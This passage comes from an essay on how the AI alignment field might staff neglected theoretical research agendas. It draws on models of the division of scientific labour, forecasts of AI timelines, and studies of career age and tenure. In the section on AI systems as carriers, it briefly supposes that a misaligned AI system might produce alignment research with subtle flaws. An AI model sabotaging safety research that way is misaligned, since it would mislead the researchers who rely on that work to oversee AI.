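Muldoon and Weisberg found by simulation that one such cause is scientists' limited knowledge of what others are working on. In their model, 500 scientists chose between two equally promising projects, one of which needed more people. When every scientist knew what the others were doing, they divided sensibly between the projects. As Muldoon and Weisberg restricted what each could see, more chose the easier project, until nobody worked on the harder one. They argue that the priority rule would make the crowding worse.

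Alignment researchers may be better informed than these simulated scientists, since their field is small and publishes rough headcounts. But Muldoon and Weisberg also found that disagreement about how hard the projects were could cause crowding even with full information. Too many scientists chose the easier project in a population of 500, but too many chose the harder one in a population of 50, so the result doesn't show that every field neglects its hard problems.

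The priority rule also requires people to recognise a discovery when someone makes it. Kitcher stipulated that any answer his chemists reached would be recognisably right or wrong, but alignment theorists can't count on that. If colleagues would recognise only one in four successes on an illegible agenda, a prize-seeker's chance of getting credit is a quarter of the chance of success, and the agenda will attract fewer people than it deserves. No source here applies Strevens's argument to alignment, but illegibility seems to undermine his case that the priority rule would draw enough researchers to neglected agendas.

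Even perfect recognition might not be enough. In *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) challenged the common view that scientists do best when institutions leave them alone. In their simulations, scientists choose between competing approaches and learn from the results. A scientist who tries an approach that looks inferior will probably lose by it, but everyone learns from the attempt, so each has a reason to leave the exploring to others.

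Suppose testing a neglected idea sets a researcher back 3 units of progress and gives every member of her ten-person field information worth 1 unit. She would lose 2 units overall, so she doesn't run the test, even though the field as a whole would gain 7. Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that actively encouraging unpopular, risky science would sometimes help.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tests a related claim from the same family of models, that scientists can do better by communicating less because bad luck in one laboratory then misleads fewer people. It finds a benefit only when the problem is very hard, with few researchers, little data at a time and small differences between the theories. In the original simulations, the better option succeeded 50.1 per cent of the time and the worse one 50 per cent. When the difference was larger,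 the simulated scientists found the better option anyway, and communicating less only slowed them down.

Alignment theory has few researchers and very little data, so it may be one of the hard cases. But Rosenstock and colleagues' result is a reason to check that the field resembles a simulation before basing policy on it.

There is also evidence that some scientists explore a good deal without being told to. *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff* (Zhuo, 2025) studies structural biology laboratories that ran nearly a million experimental trials on more than 300,000 projects between 2000 and 2015. An earlier version, *Exploit or Explore?*, reports that the laboratories explored extensively and would have had substantially fewer results and citations if they had not.

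This counts against a general claim that scientists explore too little, but it's less reassuring about alignment. A large laboratory keeps much of the benefit of its exploring and can use what it learns on its next project, while a lone theorist on a short grant gives up time for an attempt that mostly helps other people. Structural biologists also find out fairly quickly whether a trial has worked.

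### Can anyone assign researchers to agendas?

In the calculations so far, a planner assigns researchers to agendas, but alignment has no such planner. A funder can offer money for work on an agenda, but the people who apply may not believe in it.

Kitcher argued that a scientist who believes the better-supported theory has no reason to work on its rival if she only wants to hold true beliefs, since working on a theory that is probably false will probably lead to more falsehoods. He thought that doing so makes sense only for a scientist who cares about what the whole community eventually finds out, and that such a scientist should accept in advance that the job of pursuing the inferior theory might fall to her.

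An unbeliever could therefore reasonably take the job, but she might not do it well. No study cited here compares believers with unbelievers, so what follows is inference. Conviction may matter little on an experimental agenda with a list of planned tests, because colleagues can see whether someone has run them. But a theorist in agent foundations decides which definition to try next and when to abandon a proof. If she thinks the approach is hopeless, she may choose questions that will make a respectable paper, and her funder will struggle to notice.

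This affects the two cases in the table differently. If the junior is strong in mainstream work, an unconvinced mathematician is still the right choice as long as he produces anything on the neglected agenda, because the alternative total is only 5. If the junior is weak in mainstream work, her output on the neglected agenda has to stay above 2 for the arrangement to be worthwhile. If that output is 3 units instead of 4, the most it's worth paying to cover her career cost falls from 2 units to 1.

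A holdout also needs less conviction than it might seem. She can give the agenda a 2 per cent chance of success and still work hard on it, provided she thinks that somebody ought to try and that she is a sensible person to do it. Many more people could honestly say this than could say that agent foundations is the most likely route to aligned AI.

Stronger conviction helps keep people going. Kitcher was glad that the geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysical arguments seemed to rule it out. But Joseph Priestley was just as persistent about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, and he was wrong. Kitcher thought Priestley's persistence also helped the community, as long as only a handful of chemists shared it.

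The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2009) adds that a field's diversity should be transient, lasting long enough to test the alternatives and then ending. A researcher who would never abandon an agenda can't provide this kind of diversity. The applicants most willing to take on an agenda are also likely to be those who rate it most highly, perhaps too highly, so a funder shouldn't rely on their estimate of its promise.

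Training also limits a funder's choice. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science shape the spread of researchers, along with something like an invisible hand. If a field teaches every newcomer to run experiments on language models, few people in it will be able to take up a mathematical agenda, however much funders later offer to pay them.

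### How much time is left

An agenda that needs ten years is worth less if advanced AI arrives in three. Kitcher's model for choosing between rival theories allows for a deadline, which he called the time of reckoning. In that model, a field should split its effort if

*r* × *w* > *d* × *W*

where *r* is the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems by the deadline, given enough people, and *d* is how much more probable the favoured theory is than its rival. *W* is the value of having had everyone on the true theory from the start, and *w* is the smaller value of settling the question after a split.

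Suppose the favoured theory has a 55 per cent probability and its rival 45 per cent, so *d* is 0.1, and let *W* be 10 and *w* be 6. If *r* is 0.5, the left side is 3 and the right side is 1, so the field should split. If a nearer deadline cuts *r* to 0.1, the left side falls to 0.6 and everyone should work on the favoured theory.

Forecasts of the deadline differ by decades. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (September 2026) set itself a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In July 2026, the list of artificial general intelligence (AGI) questions on the forecasting site Metaculus showed that about 1,900 forecasters put the first general AI system at October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gave a median expert date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century.

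These dates are for different things. OpenAI's is a goal for its own product, while the institute asked about AI that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also warned, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Planning on having until 2050 would be unwise, as would treating OpenAI's target as fact.

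A funder doesn't have to settle how fast AI will progress. Suppose the neglected agenda needs eight years, and has its 5 per cent promise if it gets them. Someone who expects fast progress might see a 30 per cent chance of having eight years, and someone who expects slow progress an 80 per cent chance. That reduces the agenda's promise to 1.5 per cent on the fast view and 4 per cent on the slow view. With *k* at 0.1, the agenda should get its first researcher once the mainstream agenda has, on the fast view, 36 people or, on the slow view, 26. The technical field has about 600 people, so the two sides could agree to fund somebody.

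They would disagree if extra people help more slowly. With *k* at 0.01 and only a 1 per cent chance of having eight years, the mainstream agenda would need 691 researchers first, more than the whole field. The calculation also favours the mainstream agenda by leaving its promise unchanged, since a near deadline would hurt experimental work too.

Short timelines favour researchers still working on an unfashionable agenda and mathematicians who can start quickly, while long timelines favour training new people. A junior researcher who needs three years to learn the mathematics has one productive year if four years remain and seventeen if twenty remain.

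### AI systems as carriers

If AI systems could do the work of an unfashionable agenda, no researcher would have to risk a career on it, and the field would give up only other uses of the same computing power. Kitcher's threshold would then be easier to meet, because the field could put more work into an agenda that is unlikely to succeed without taking researchers off other projects.

This might happen in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, as described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

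A Lean proof shows that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe any AI system that people will build, or that the theorem would help to align one. Agent foundations research by humans is already hard to evaluate because it requires those judgements. If an AI system produced a thousand correct theorems about idealised agents, researchers would still have to make the same judgements, and for many more papers.

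AI systems have done less well at research on less clearly defined questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish how good AI systems are at research, and newer models may do better, but these cases show that an agent can carry out a project competently without producing something that experts accept.

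If that pattern holds, comparative advantage suggests that AI systems should prove theorems and run experiments while people choose the questions and judge the answers. A good holdout would then need less skill at long proofs, and more of a sense of which definitions are worth studying. A person with that sense could also get further alone, which would help an agenda that can't recruit enough researchers.

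Capable AI systems would weaken the argument for holdouts, since a dropped agenda might no longer take years to restart. If an AI system could learn infra-Bayesianism from the published papers in an afternoon, the field would lose less by letting the agenda lapse. It would still lose what the current researchers know but have never written down, such as which promising definitions failed and why.

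Letting AI systems take over the work entirely would also be risky, since a misaligned system might produce alignment research with subtle flaws. Formal proof guards against faulty deductions but not badly chosen definitions, so someone who understands the agenda still has to read the definitions. That person also needs access to the model, and OpenAI controls access to its mathematical system.

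## Junior and senior researchers compared

Learning which definitions are worth studying usually takes years, so senior researchers seem well suited to carrying an unfashionable agenda. After three years without results, a 55-year-old researcher without tenure can still show a mainstream employer her earlier papers, while a 25-year-old student has none. The researcher may have savings to live on between grants, although she may also have a mortgage and children. She is also freer to choose her own topic, since a student usually needs a supervisor's approval.

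The student has thirty more working years before retirement at 65, but that advantage disappears if advanced AI arrives within ten years.

Junior and senior researchers also differ in how attached they are to what they already know. Several large studies of this difference seem at first to contradict each other.

### Who takes up a new idea first

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. In 1988 the sociologist Peter Messeri tested this on plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust is made of large moving plates. Most earth scientists rejected any large sideways movement of the crust until 1966 and 1967, when discoveries about the sea floor, magnetism and earthquakes changed their minds.

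Messeri read the publications of 96 North American earth scientists and identified the year each began to work on the assumption that the crust moves. The few who had done so by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. For those who started in 1964, the gap was 23 years. It narrowed from 1966, as opinion shifted, and then reversed.

His explanation was career risk. While most colleagues regard a theory as heresy, only people with secure positions can safely adopt it. Once it is respectable, younger scientists adopt it faster. He pointed to a similar pattern in eighteenth-century French chemistry, where the first converts to the oxygen theory were middle-aged men close to its author, Antoine Lavoisier, and younger chemists led its adoption only after 1785.

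Messeri's averages for the early years are based on few converts, and he studied a theory that came to be accepted. Older scientists may have been just as ready to adopt risky theories that failed. Still, an alignment researcher who takes up agent foundations today is in a similar position to a geologist who accepted in 1963 that continents move, except that the geologist had to wait only a few years for colleagues to agree.

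Younger researchers adopt new ideas faster when the ideas are less controversial. In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya analysed the text of nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946. They identified the most common words and short phrases and when each first appeared, according to Physics Today's *Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas* (2015). The most common was "polymerase chain reaction", a technique for copying DNA, which appeared in more than 176,000 titles or abstracts. Articles by younger researchers were more likely to use such terms early, though BioEd Online reported that the newest scientists were an exception. The method measured only how willing researchers were to adopt ideas, which other people might have proposed.

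Packalen and Bhattacharya counted a term only if it later became popular, so someone who spent twenty years on an idea that nobody else adopted would have earned no credit for it. Their result therefore describes the students who rushed into emergent misalignment much better than it describes anyone who might join a neglected agenda.

### Who overturns old ideas, and who keeps them

A larger project asks whether scientists replace old ideas as they age. Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, describes an article in Science by Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans, who followed 12.5 million scholars publishing between 1960 and 2020. As scholars got further from their first publication, they made more unusual combinations of earlier work, but their papers became less disruptive. A paper is disruptive, in this sense, if later researchers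 cite it and ignore the older papers it cites:

*D* = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

Here *i* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *j* is the number that cite both, and *k* is the number that cite only the references. If these are 60, 20 and 20, *D* is 0.4.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that *D* measures only a change in citations. A paper with only three relevant later papers can score 0.33, although nobody would call it a breakthrough. In the Science data, the countries with the highest shares of disruptive papers are Iraq, at 57.5 per cent, and Nigeria, at 56 per cent, compared with 26.9 per cent for China. They suggest this may be because small or poorly funded research systems have different referencing habits.

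This is a strong objection. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) reports that several related indices decline with academic age, but these indices are also built from citations, so the finding doesn't remove the doubt.

The evidence that scientists become attached to old work is better, because it doesn't depend on a theory of what a breakthrough is. In *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, Cui, Wu and Evans (2022) examined 1.1 million scholars who had published for at least twenty years. Over a forty-year career, the average age of the papers they cited rose from eight years to twelve. The work a scientist cited most often over a career typically dated from just before the scientist's first paper. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) found that, from about age 41, professors cite older literature as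 they age.

These results are compatible with Messeri's. Most older scientists can stay with familiar ideas even if the few people who first embrace a heresy are also older, because older scientists can more easily take the risk. A holdout has to persist with an idea that colleagues have dropped, rather than adopt a new idea or overturn an old one, so attachment to the work of one's youth is useful. A holdout whose papers extend twenty-year-old decision theory would probably get a low *D*, since later authors would cite the old papers too.

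A senior researcher who has worked on agent foundations since graduate school will probably stay with it, and one who became known for work on language models will be hard to recruit to it. Cui and colleagues found that early success made the references scientists cited age faster, perhaps because they kept returning to the work that brought them acclaim. Older scientists were also more likely to contrast their work critically with that of younger authors. A field should take this into account if it relies on eminent mainstream researchers to assess a student's unusual proposal.

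Knowledge stays useful longer in some subjects than in others. The papers that mathematicians cite are about 13 years old on average, compared with seven for computer scientists, and Cui and colleagues attribute this to how little methods of proof change. A theorist returning to agent foundations after ten years could probably still use most of what she knew, unlike an engineer returning to language models.

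### The case for and against juniors

Junior researchers suffer the most career damage from working on an unfashionable agenda. They also have little basis for judging whether an agenda is sound. Someone six months into the subject can't easily tell a deep problem from a confused one, and may choose whichever agenda has the most persuasive advocate.

In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), the alignment researcher Richard Ngo told newcomers to find the best mentor they could, even outside alignment, and to choose work with fast feedback. He warned the many juniors he met who wanted to do conceptual research that it is useless until it leads to code or theorems, which they would have to produce themselves. He said juniors could not plan to work mainly at a high level, though a senior researcher with intuitions from hands-on work might manage it.

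Ngo listed Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda among the theoretical work that most excited him, and thought even partial success could matter a great deal. But he wasn't optimistic that any of the theoretical directions would work out, and he believed that success in them depended on a rare combination of mathematical skill, knowledge of machine learning theory and philosophical intuition. On that view, most juniors who try will fail, and will have set back their careers for nothing.

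His advice is more than three years old. Now that AI systems can write many proofs, beginners can turn an idea into a theorem more easily than they could in 2023. The advice about feedback is less dated, because beginners still struggle to judge definitions.

Junior researchers have no past work to defend. The essay *On the Process of Becoming a Great Scientist* points out that Einstein did his best work as an unknown patent clerk, with no reputation at stake and no party line to follow. But it also calls promoting new ideas a minefield for one's career. Students who promote such ideas still risk their future careers.

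The better argument for juniors is that a crowded mainstream agenda loses little when one of them leaves. A senior researcher is harder to replace because she also trains other people, and Ngo thought alignment was short of mentors. If she supervises four students and moves to a neglected agenda, the mainstream agenda loses her work and some of theirs.

Original work doesn't require someone at either end of a career. *The Aging of Biomedical Research in the United States* (Matthews, Calhoun and colleagues, 2011) looked at 96 scientists who won Nobel Prizes for biomedical work between 1980 and 2010, and found that they did the prize-winning research at an average age of 41. The sample leaves out people who tried and failed at that age, but it gives funders no reason to insist on youth.

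### Recruiting people with a physicist's training

In December 2024 John Wentworth proposed recruiting people with more technical knowledge than most newcomers to AI alignment have. He thought that much of the field worked on problems because they were easy, and he blamed recruitment through effective altruism student clubs. In his view, those clubs attracted fairly standard science and engineering undergraduates, who couldn't see where to start on the hardest problems, though physicists often could. He thought these problems required roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc.

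Wentworth, who has only an undergraduate degree, values physicists for how much applied mathematics they know, not for their qualifications. He values this knowledge because researchers often make progress by noticing that an alignment problem resembles one in another subject and borrowing the tools. He thinks people could learn most of this mathematics by themselves if they could stay motivated. He also wanted the newcomers to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that the field's incentives wouldn't pull them back towards easier problems.

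Critics disputed Wentworth's account of who joins the field. At MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, undergraduates had made up only about 20 per cent of recent participants, and about half were working professionals. Others doubted that technical knowledge was what the field lacked. They thought it might lack people willing to stay confused for years, which a physics degree doesn't guarantee. One critic asked whether anybody had checked that physicists make progress on these problems, rather than just spending longer stuck on them. Wentworth's evidence was largely his impression of people he had met, including at a conference on alignment theory.

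The most serious objection was that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones. If so, most of them are wrong, and a capable physicist could spend ten years on an irrelevant problem. Seeing a way to start on a problem doesn't show that it matters. A funder who adopts Wentworth's proposal would still need to ask each recruit what result would make them stop.

The proposal has a practical advantage that doesn't depend on Wentworth's view of physicists. A physics postdoc already has a doctorate, so if she fails at alignment, she still has a credential that employers understand. If she has little chance of a permanent post in physics, she also gives up less by leaving than her ability would suggest. But she would enter alignment as a beginner with few potential mentors. One physics doctoral student who read the proposal offered to be an underpaid assistant to anyone with grand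 theoretical ambitions, but the only opening the student knew of was MATS. This is only one case, but it suggests that places to learn may be scarcer than willing physicists.

Research on breadth gives Wentworth some support. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, measured how quickly scientists enter new fields as they publish. They fitted each career to the formula

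*F* ∝ *N*^*β*

where *N* is the number of papers and *F* the number of fields they cover. Herbert Simon, who worked on psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, had a *β* of 0.72, so doubling his papers increased his fields by about 65 per cent. For the particle physicist Giovanni Abbiendi, with a *β* of 0.23, the increase was about 17 per cent.

Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years, the quarter with the highest *β* were about as likely to write a highly disruptive paper late in their careers as the quarter with the lowest *β* were early in theirs. The high-*β* scientists were also less attached to the literature of their youth and published fewer papers. The finding about disruptive papers relies on the disputed disruption index, but the finding about attachment doesn't.

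This makes a previous change of field a good sign for a funder who wants to bring an established researcher into a neglected agenda. The case for physicists in general is less clear, since Lin and colleagues' example of a narrow specialist is a physicist. The study also provides little evidence about persistence, and someone who has happily changed field four times may do so again.

### When the senior researchers leave

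If only senior researchers work on an agenda, it ends when they retire, lose interest or die. Suppose each researcher has a 10 per cent chance of leaving each year, independently of the others, and nobody joins. The rate is hypothetical, but the two group sizes match Arb Research's estimate for the learning-theoretic agenda and the number of people it listed for agent foundations.

| Years from now | Chance that all 3 researchers have left | Chance that all 8 have left |
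|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | under 1% |
| 10 | 28% | 3% |
| 20 | 68% | 35% |

The true risk is probably higher, because departures aren't independent. One funder's decision or one institute's closure can remove several people at once. The agenda may also be in trouble before the last person leaves, because a newcomer who needs three years to learn the subject also needs someone to teach it.

A field can benefit from losing a leading figure. Cui and colleagues cite a study of nearly 500 star life scientists who died early, which found that innovation in their subfields increased afterwards. But a subfield of the life sciences has many other researchers ready to take over. If one of three people leaves the learning-theoretic agenda, there may be nobody to replace them.

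Preventing this takes very few juniors. With three researchers and a 10 per cent annual departure rate, the agenda loses 0.3 people a year, so about every three years it would need one new recruit who stays. That recruit's career prospects would still suffer badly, but a field could afford to compensate one person every few years.

Researchers who will take over an unfashionable agenda should start early. Lin and colleagues compared 87,840 scientists with their main advisers and found that students tended to resemble their advisers in how widely they moved between fields, though the resemblance was slightly weaker for an adviser's later students. Breadth isn't the same as commitment to an agenda, but the unwritten knowledge of a researcher who has stayed with an unfashionable agenda probably also takes years of close work to pass on.

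Pairing juniors with seniors may also improve the research. Packalen and Bhattacharya found that the biomedical papers most likely to try newer ideas had a young first author and a more experienced last author. Baten (2025), who analysed more than 28 million articles, found that teams with more beginners were more disruptive, and that disruption was high when the beginners worked with co-authors who had disruptive records. Both findings are correlations, and good senior researchers may attract good students. Even if pairing doesn't improve the research, it gives the junior someone who can judge the work and write a reference.

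### Trying an agenda for a few months

A short trial would let more junior researchers attempt an agenda without committing to it. Suppose one in five newcomers is suited to agent foundations, and a three-year attempt has a career cost of $180,000, as in the earlier example. If five newcomers each spend three years, the total cost is $900,000. If they first try the work for six months, and the four who aren't suited leave at a cost of $20,000 each, the total falls to $260,000.

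These savings depend on six months being long enough to tell who is suited to the work. Wentworth described how a trial can mislead: one beginner spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and changes subject, while another picks an easier problem, produces results and continues with funders' approval. Across a whole field, trials that reward output will shift researchers from hard agendas to easy ones, even if everyone involved is honest.

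A trial for a theoretical agenda has to test something other than results, such as whether the newcomer can explain why earlier proposals failed, find a mistake in a proof or improve a definition. The mentor has to know the agenda, and agent foundations has only eight people, so mentors' time limits how many trials the field can run. A mentor may also judge newcomers by whether they agree with her, so someone outside the agenda should see the work too.

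### Splitting time with legible work

A researcher could take Benson-Tilsen's advice about legible work further by spending half the week on the agenda and half on something mainstream employers recognise. This makes it easier for her to return to other work and brings her into contact with people who disagree with her, which is useful if her own subject offers little feedback.

The drawback of working on an agenda part-time is that some of the work still takes the same number of hours each week. Suppose a researcher needs ten hours a week to follow the literature and keep a difficult problem in her head. Cutting her time on the agenda from 40 hours a week to 20 would reduce the time left to make progress from 30 hours to ten.

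Suppose also that splitting her time halves her loss on returning to mainstream work, from $200,000 to $100,000, and cuts her chance of recognised results from 10 per cent to 3 per cent. Her career cost falls from $180,000 to $97,000, so splitting her time is safer for her. But the cost per weekly hour she has for progress rises from $6,000 to $9,700, which makes the research more expensive for the field.

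Part-time work may be enough to keep an agenda alive, because someone who spends half the week on it can still remember why past attempts failed and can still teach. It is less suited to solving a problem that needs long stretches of concentration.

The best time to split work between a mainstream project and an unfashionable agenda may be early in a career. A junior researcher could do the mainstream project first, publish one good paper from it, and then give the agenda most of her time, with the paper to fall back on. The danger is that she stays with the mainstream work. By the time she has a reputation, she'll also have students, collaborators and a familiar set of references, and Cui and colleagues' results suggest that few people leave those behind.

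## Tenured academics

Tenure ought to make it easier for academics to leave fashionable work. In 1940 an American association of professors and one of colleges declared that tenure existed to protect freedom in teaching and research and to give academics enough economic security to attract able people. Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2018), in *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*, quote that declaration and add an economist's argument for tenure: "Trying to do something innovative and failing looks a lot like shirking." An employer who can't tell the difference will sometimes dismiss people who attempted hard problems and failed, so sensible employees will avoid those problems unless their jobs are safe.

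The argument applies well to illegible alignment agendas. A tenured professor of mathematics who takes up agent foundations keeps her job, salary and choice of topic, even if she proves nothing for six years and her head of department thinks the subject is nonsense.

Tenure doesn't guarantee a professor grants, computing power, students or the respect of her colleagues. How much this matters depends on the agenda. Proving theorems about idealised agents takes little besides time. Testing singular learning theory also requires training neural networks and finding people who can write the code.

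The security of a permanent post also depends on the institution. Australian Catholic University recruited the philosopher Stephen Finlay and others to permanent positions at its Dianoia Institute, but closed the institute a few years later and ended its researchers' contracts. According to Daily Nous' *Finlay to Illinois at Urbana-Champaign* (2025), the university assured Finlay in 2023 that he would keep his job, but let him go in 2024.

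### What academics do after tenure

*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, later published in PNAS) is the largest study of how academics use this security. It compares what 12,611 academics in 15 disciplines published in the five years before tenure with what they published in the five years after. All of them won tenure at American universities between 2012 and 2015.

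On average, academics' publication rate rose until the year before tenure, then stayed close to that peak. Output stayed high in biology, chemistry and other laboratory subjects, but it fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science, where most people published less after tenure than before. The theoretical alignment agendas are more like mathematics than biology, so a funder should expect a tenured theorist to publish slowly.

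After tenure, academics' papers became more novel, but a smaller share of them were hits, which Tripodi and colleagues defined as the 5 per cent most cited in their subfield and year. Academics also tended to write their most cited paper before tenure. The researchers counted a paper as novel if at least about a tenth of the journal pairs in its reference list appeared together less often than chance would predict.

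The rise in novelty was small. Tripodi and colleagues found that papers written after tenure were 1.6 percentage points more likely to be novel than the same person's earlier papers in the same subfield, and 0.7 points more likely than their earlier papers in the same journal. *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (Kellogg Insight, 2025), published by the business school where several of the researchers work, makes the change sound larger by saying that professors were "much more likely" to do research new to science after tenure.

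About two-thirds of academics also started at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about a third dropped at least one old topic, but almost nobody dropped all their old topics. The study identified topics by using an algorithm to group each person's papers by shared references. Among the roughly 5,000 people who started a new topic, papers on it were hits more often than post-tenure papers on the old topic, but less often than pre-tenure papers on the old topic.

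### Whether tenure causes the change

Academics might have changed in these ways without tenure, simply because they were getting older. Tripodi and colleagues therefore looked for similar people who had not won tenure on the American system, and assembled four comparison groups:

- people with doctorates in the same subfield and year who had not received tenure by the end of the period;
- people with similar American doctorates who had moved to Britain, Germany or France, where tenure tracks are less common;
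- people with similar doctorates who worked for American government agencies, such as the national laboratories;
- staff at two large American universities whose posts were not eligible for tenure.

Publication rates changed smoothly in all four groups, without the sharp break that tenured academics showed. That break came at tenure whether people had finished their doctorates six or fourteen years earlier. This is good evidence that the tenure timetable affects how much academics publish.

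Even so, Tripodi and colleagues don't claim that tenure caused any of the changes. Tenure isn't assigned at random. People who enter the tenure track differ from those who go to a government laboratory, and universities promote people who have been doing well, partly through luck that may not last. The evidence on novelty is weaker than that on output, because novelty rose gradually, with no clear break at tenure. Scientists in general combine earlier work in more unusual ways as they age, which might explain much of the rise.

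### Why economists seem to take fewer risks

Brogaard and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tracked 980 academics who had passed through leading American economics and finance departments, from five years before tenure to ten years after. They called a paper a home run if it was among the 10 per cent most cited in its year, and a bomb if it was among the 10 per cent least cited.

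In the two years after tenure, publications and home runs each fell by about 30 per cent. Some fall was likely, because departments tend to award tenure just after a run of successes. But between the second year and the tenth, publications fell by another 15 per cent and home runs by another 35 per cent, while bombs rose by 35 per cent. Brogaard and colleagues concluded that economists take fewer risks once they have tenure.

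Their figures don't require that conclusion. Someone who avoids risk should have fewer disasters as well as fewer triumphs, but these economists had more disasters. They may have been taking greater risks and mostly failing. Suppose an economist gives up projects with a 20 per cent chance of a home run for projects with a 5 per cent chance of a far more important result. She is taking more risk, yet her rate of home runs falls by three quarters. Brogaard and colleagues looked for rarer successes by counting only the top 5 per cent of papers, and these declined too, but a result that transforms a subject is much rarer than one paper in twenty. Alternatively, the economists may have put in less effort. We can't tell from citations which explanation is right.

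The two studies agree about most of the facts. Tripodi and colleagues also found that economists publish less after tenure, and that the share of highly cited papers falls across disciplines. The studies differ about risk because Tripodi and colleagues measured it by what a paper draws on, while Brogaard and colleagues measured it by how other people received the paper.

The two studies also define a new topic differently. Brogaard and colleagues sorted leading economics and finance journals into 12 areas, such as labour economics and macroeconomics. After allowing for how long people had been academics, they found no sign that tenure made economists more likely to publish in a new area. An economist who moved from minimum wages to immigration might stay within labour economics, but would probably have a new topic by the other study's method. One who began writing for computer science journals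 wouldn't show up in Brogaard and colleagues' data.

The finding that two-thirds of academics start a new topic has no comparison figure for academics without tenure, because the four comparison groups were used only to test publication rates. The share of untenured academics who start a new topic in any given five years could be nearly as high.

### Exploring and persisting

Neither study measures whether researchers persist with an old topic, as a holdout does, rather than start a new one or cite an unusual mixture of journals. By most of these measures, a holdout would look unadventurous no matter how few others worked on her topic.

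The data that bear on persistence are discouraging. Tripodi and colleagues found that academics in every discipline published fewer papers on their old topics after winning tenure, even where total output held up. A similar shift would badly hurt an agenda with only three researchers.

But academics choose their early topics under pressure to publish, and some may have wanted to study something else. The study found that differences in how much people published were smallest in the year before tenure and grew again afterwards. This finding concerns quantity rather than subject matter, but it is consistent with people conforming until their jobs are safe. Tenure may therefore be more useful for bringing established academics into a neglected agenda than for keeping them in the work that won them tenure.

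The data would also miss many holdouts, because the analysis of topics covered only the 8,963 people with at least five papers before tenure and five after. It would exclude a theorist who wrote two long papers and a dozen forum posts. Such a person might never have won tenure anyway, since universities use the trial period to pick people who publish steadily. Very few academics in the study stopped publishing after tenure, which suggests that hardly anyone uses it to spend five years on one problem without publishing.

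It is more realistic to ask a tenured mathematician to add a neglected agenda to her existing work. Most academics seem to take up new topics this way, and it protects her standing with colleagues. But after teaching, committees and her other research, she might have only 15 hours a week for the agenda. If keeping up with it takes ten of them, as in the earlier example of part-time work, she has five left to make progress.

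### How the risk passes to students

A professor with so little time will want students, who also seem to help academics stay productive. In the laboratory disciplines, where output held up after tenure, academics wrote a larger share of their papers with people who had only just begun to publish. Single-author papers were more common in mathematics and the other disciplines where output fell. This is a correlation, and laboratory disciplines differ in other ways, such as how much they rely on grants. But a professor who works alone to spare students the risk will probably get less done.

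Her tenure doesn't protect her students. In the invented figures used earlier, the career cost was $18,000 for a tenured professor and $180,000 for a postdoc. Suppose each of her students faces the same cost as the postdoc.

| Students | Professor's career cost | Students' combined career cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $18,000 | $0 | $18,000 |
| 1 | $18,000 | $180,000 | $198,000 |
| 3 | $18,000 | $540,000 | $558,000 |

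With three students, 97 per cent of the $558,000 cost is for people without tenure. The field gets four researchers for that money, at $139,500 each. That is less than the postdoc's $180,000, but not by much. Most of the saving from recruiting tenured professors disappears once they build a research group.

The figure for students may be too high. Employers value a doctorate from a good mathematics department whatever its subject, and a student with a supervisor is more likely to produce recognised results than someone working alone. If the doctorate halved each student's loss, the total for the group would be $288,000. But all three students depend on the same agenda. If someone refutes it in their third year, they will all be looking for other work at once, with references from a professor whom mainstream employers may not know.

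The professor has little reason to weigh these risks. Every extra student advances her agenda, and she doesn't bear the consequences if the student's career suffers. New students rely on her account of the agenda's prospects. She may mislead them even if she is honest, because she probably thinks better of the agenda than anyone else in her department.

Some students do find work that uses their training. Liam Carroll wrote a master's thesis on singular learning theory at the University of Melbourne in 2021, under the mathematician Daniel Murfet. He became an AI safety researcher at the Gradient Institute in Australia, which funds his post jointly with Timaeus, the agenda's own institute. One case can't show how such students usually fare, and a student of an agenda without an institute would have to rely on the general job market.

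### Agendas that need no students

How many students a professor needs depends on the agenda. A mathematician can work alone on agent foundations or the learning-theoretic agenda, as many mathematicians do on other subjects. AI systems that prove theorems may also take over some of the routine work that students used to do. One person can also work on the theory of natural abstractions, but testing whether trained networks form the predicted concepts takes more people.

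Experiments in singular learning theory are harder to run alone. A professor could hire a software engineer to help run them instead of a doctoral student. The engineer might need a higher salary, but could return to industry with skills that employers already understand, so the work would harm their career much less than a student's. The professor would then need a grant, which tenure doesn't guarantee.

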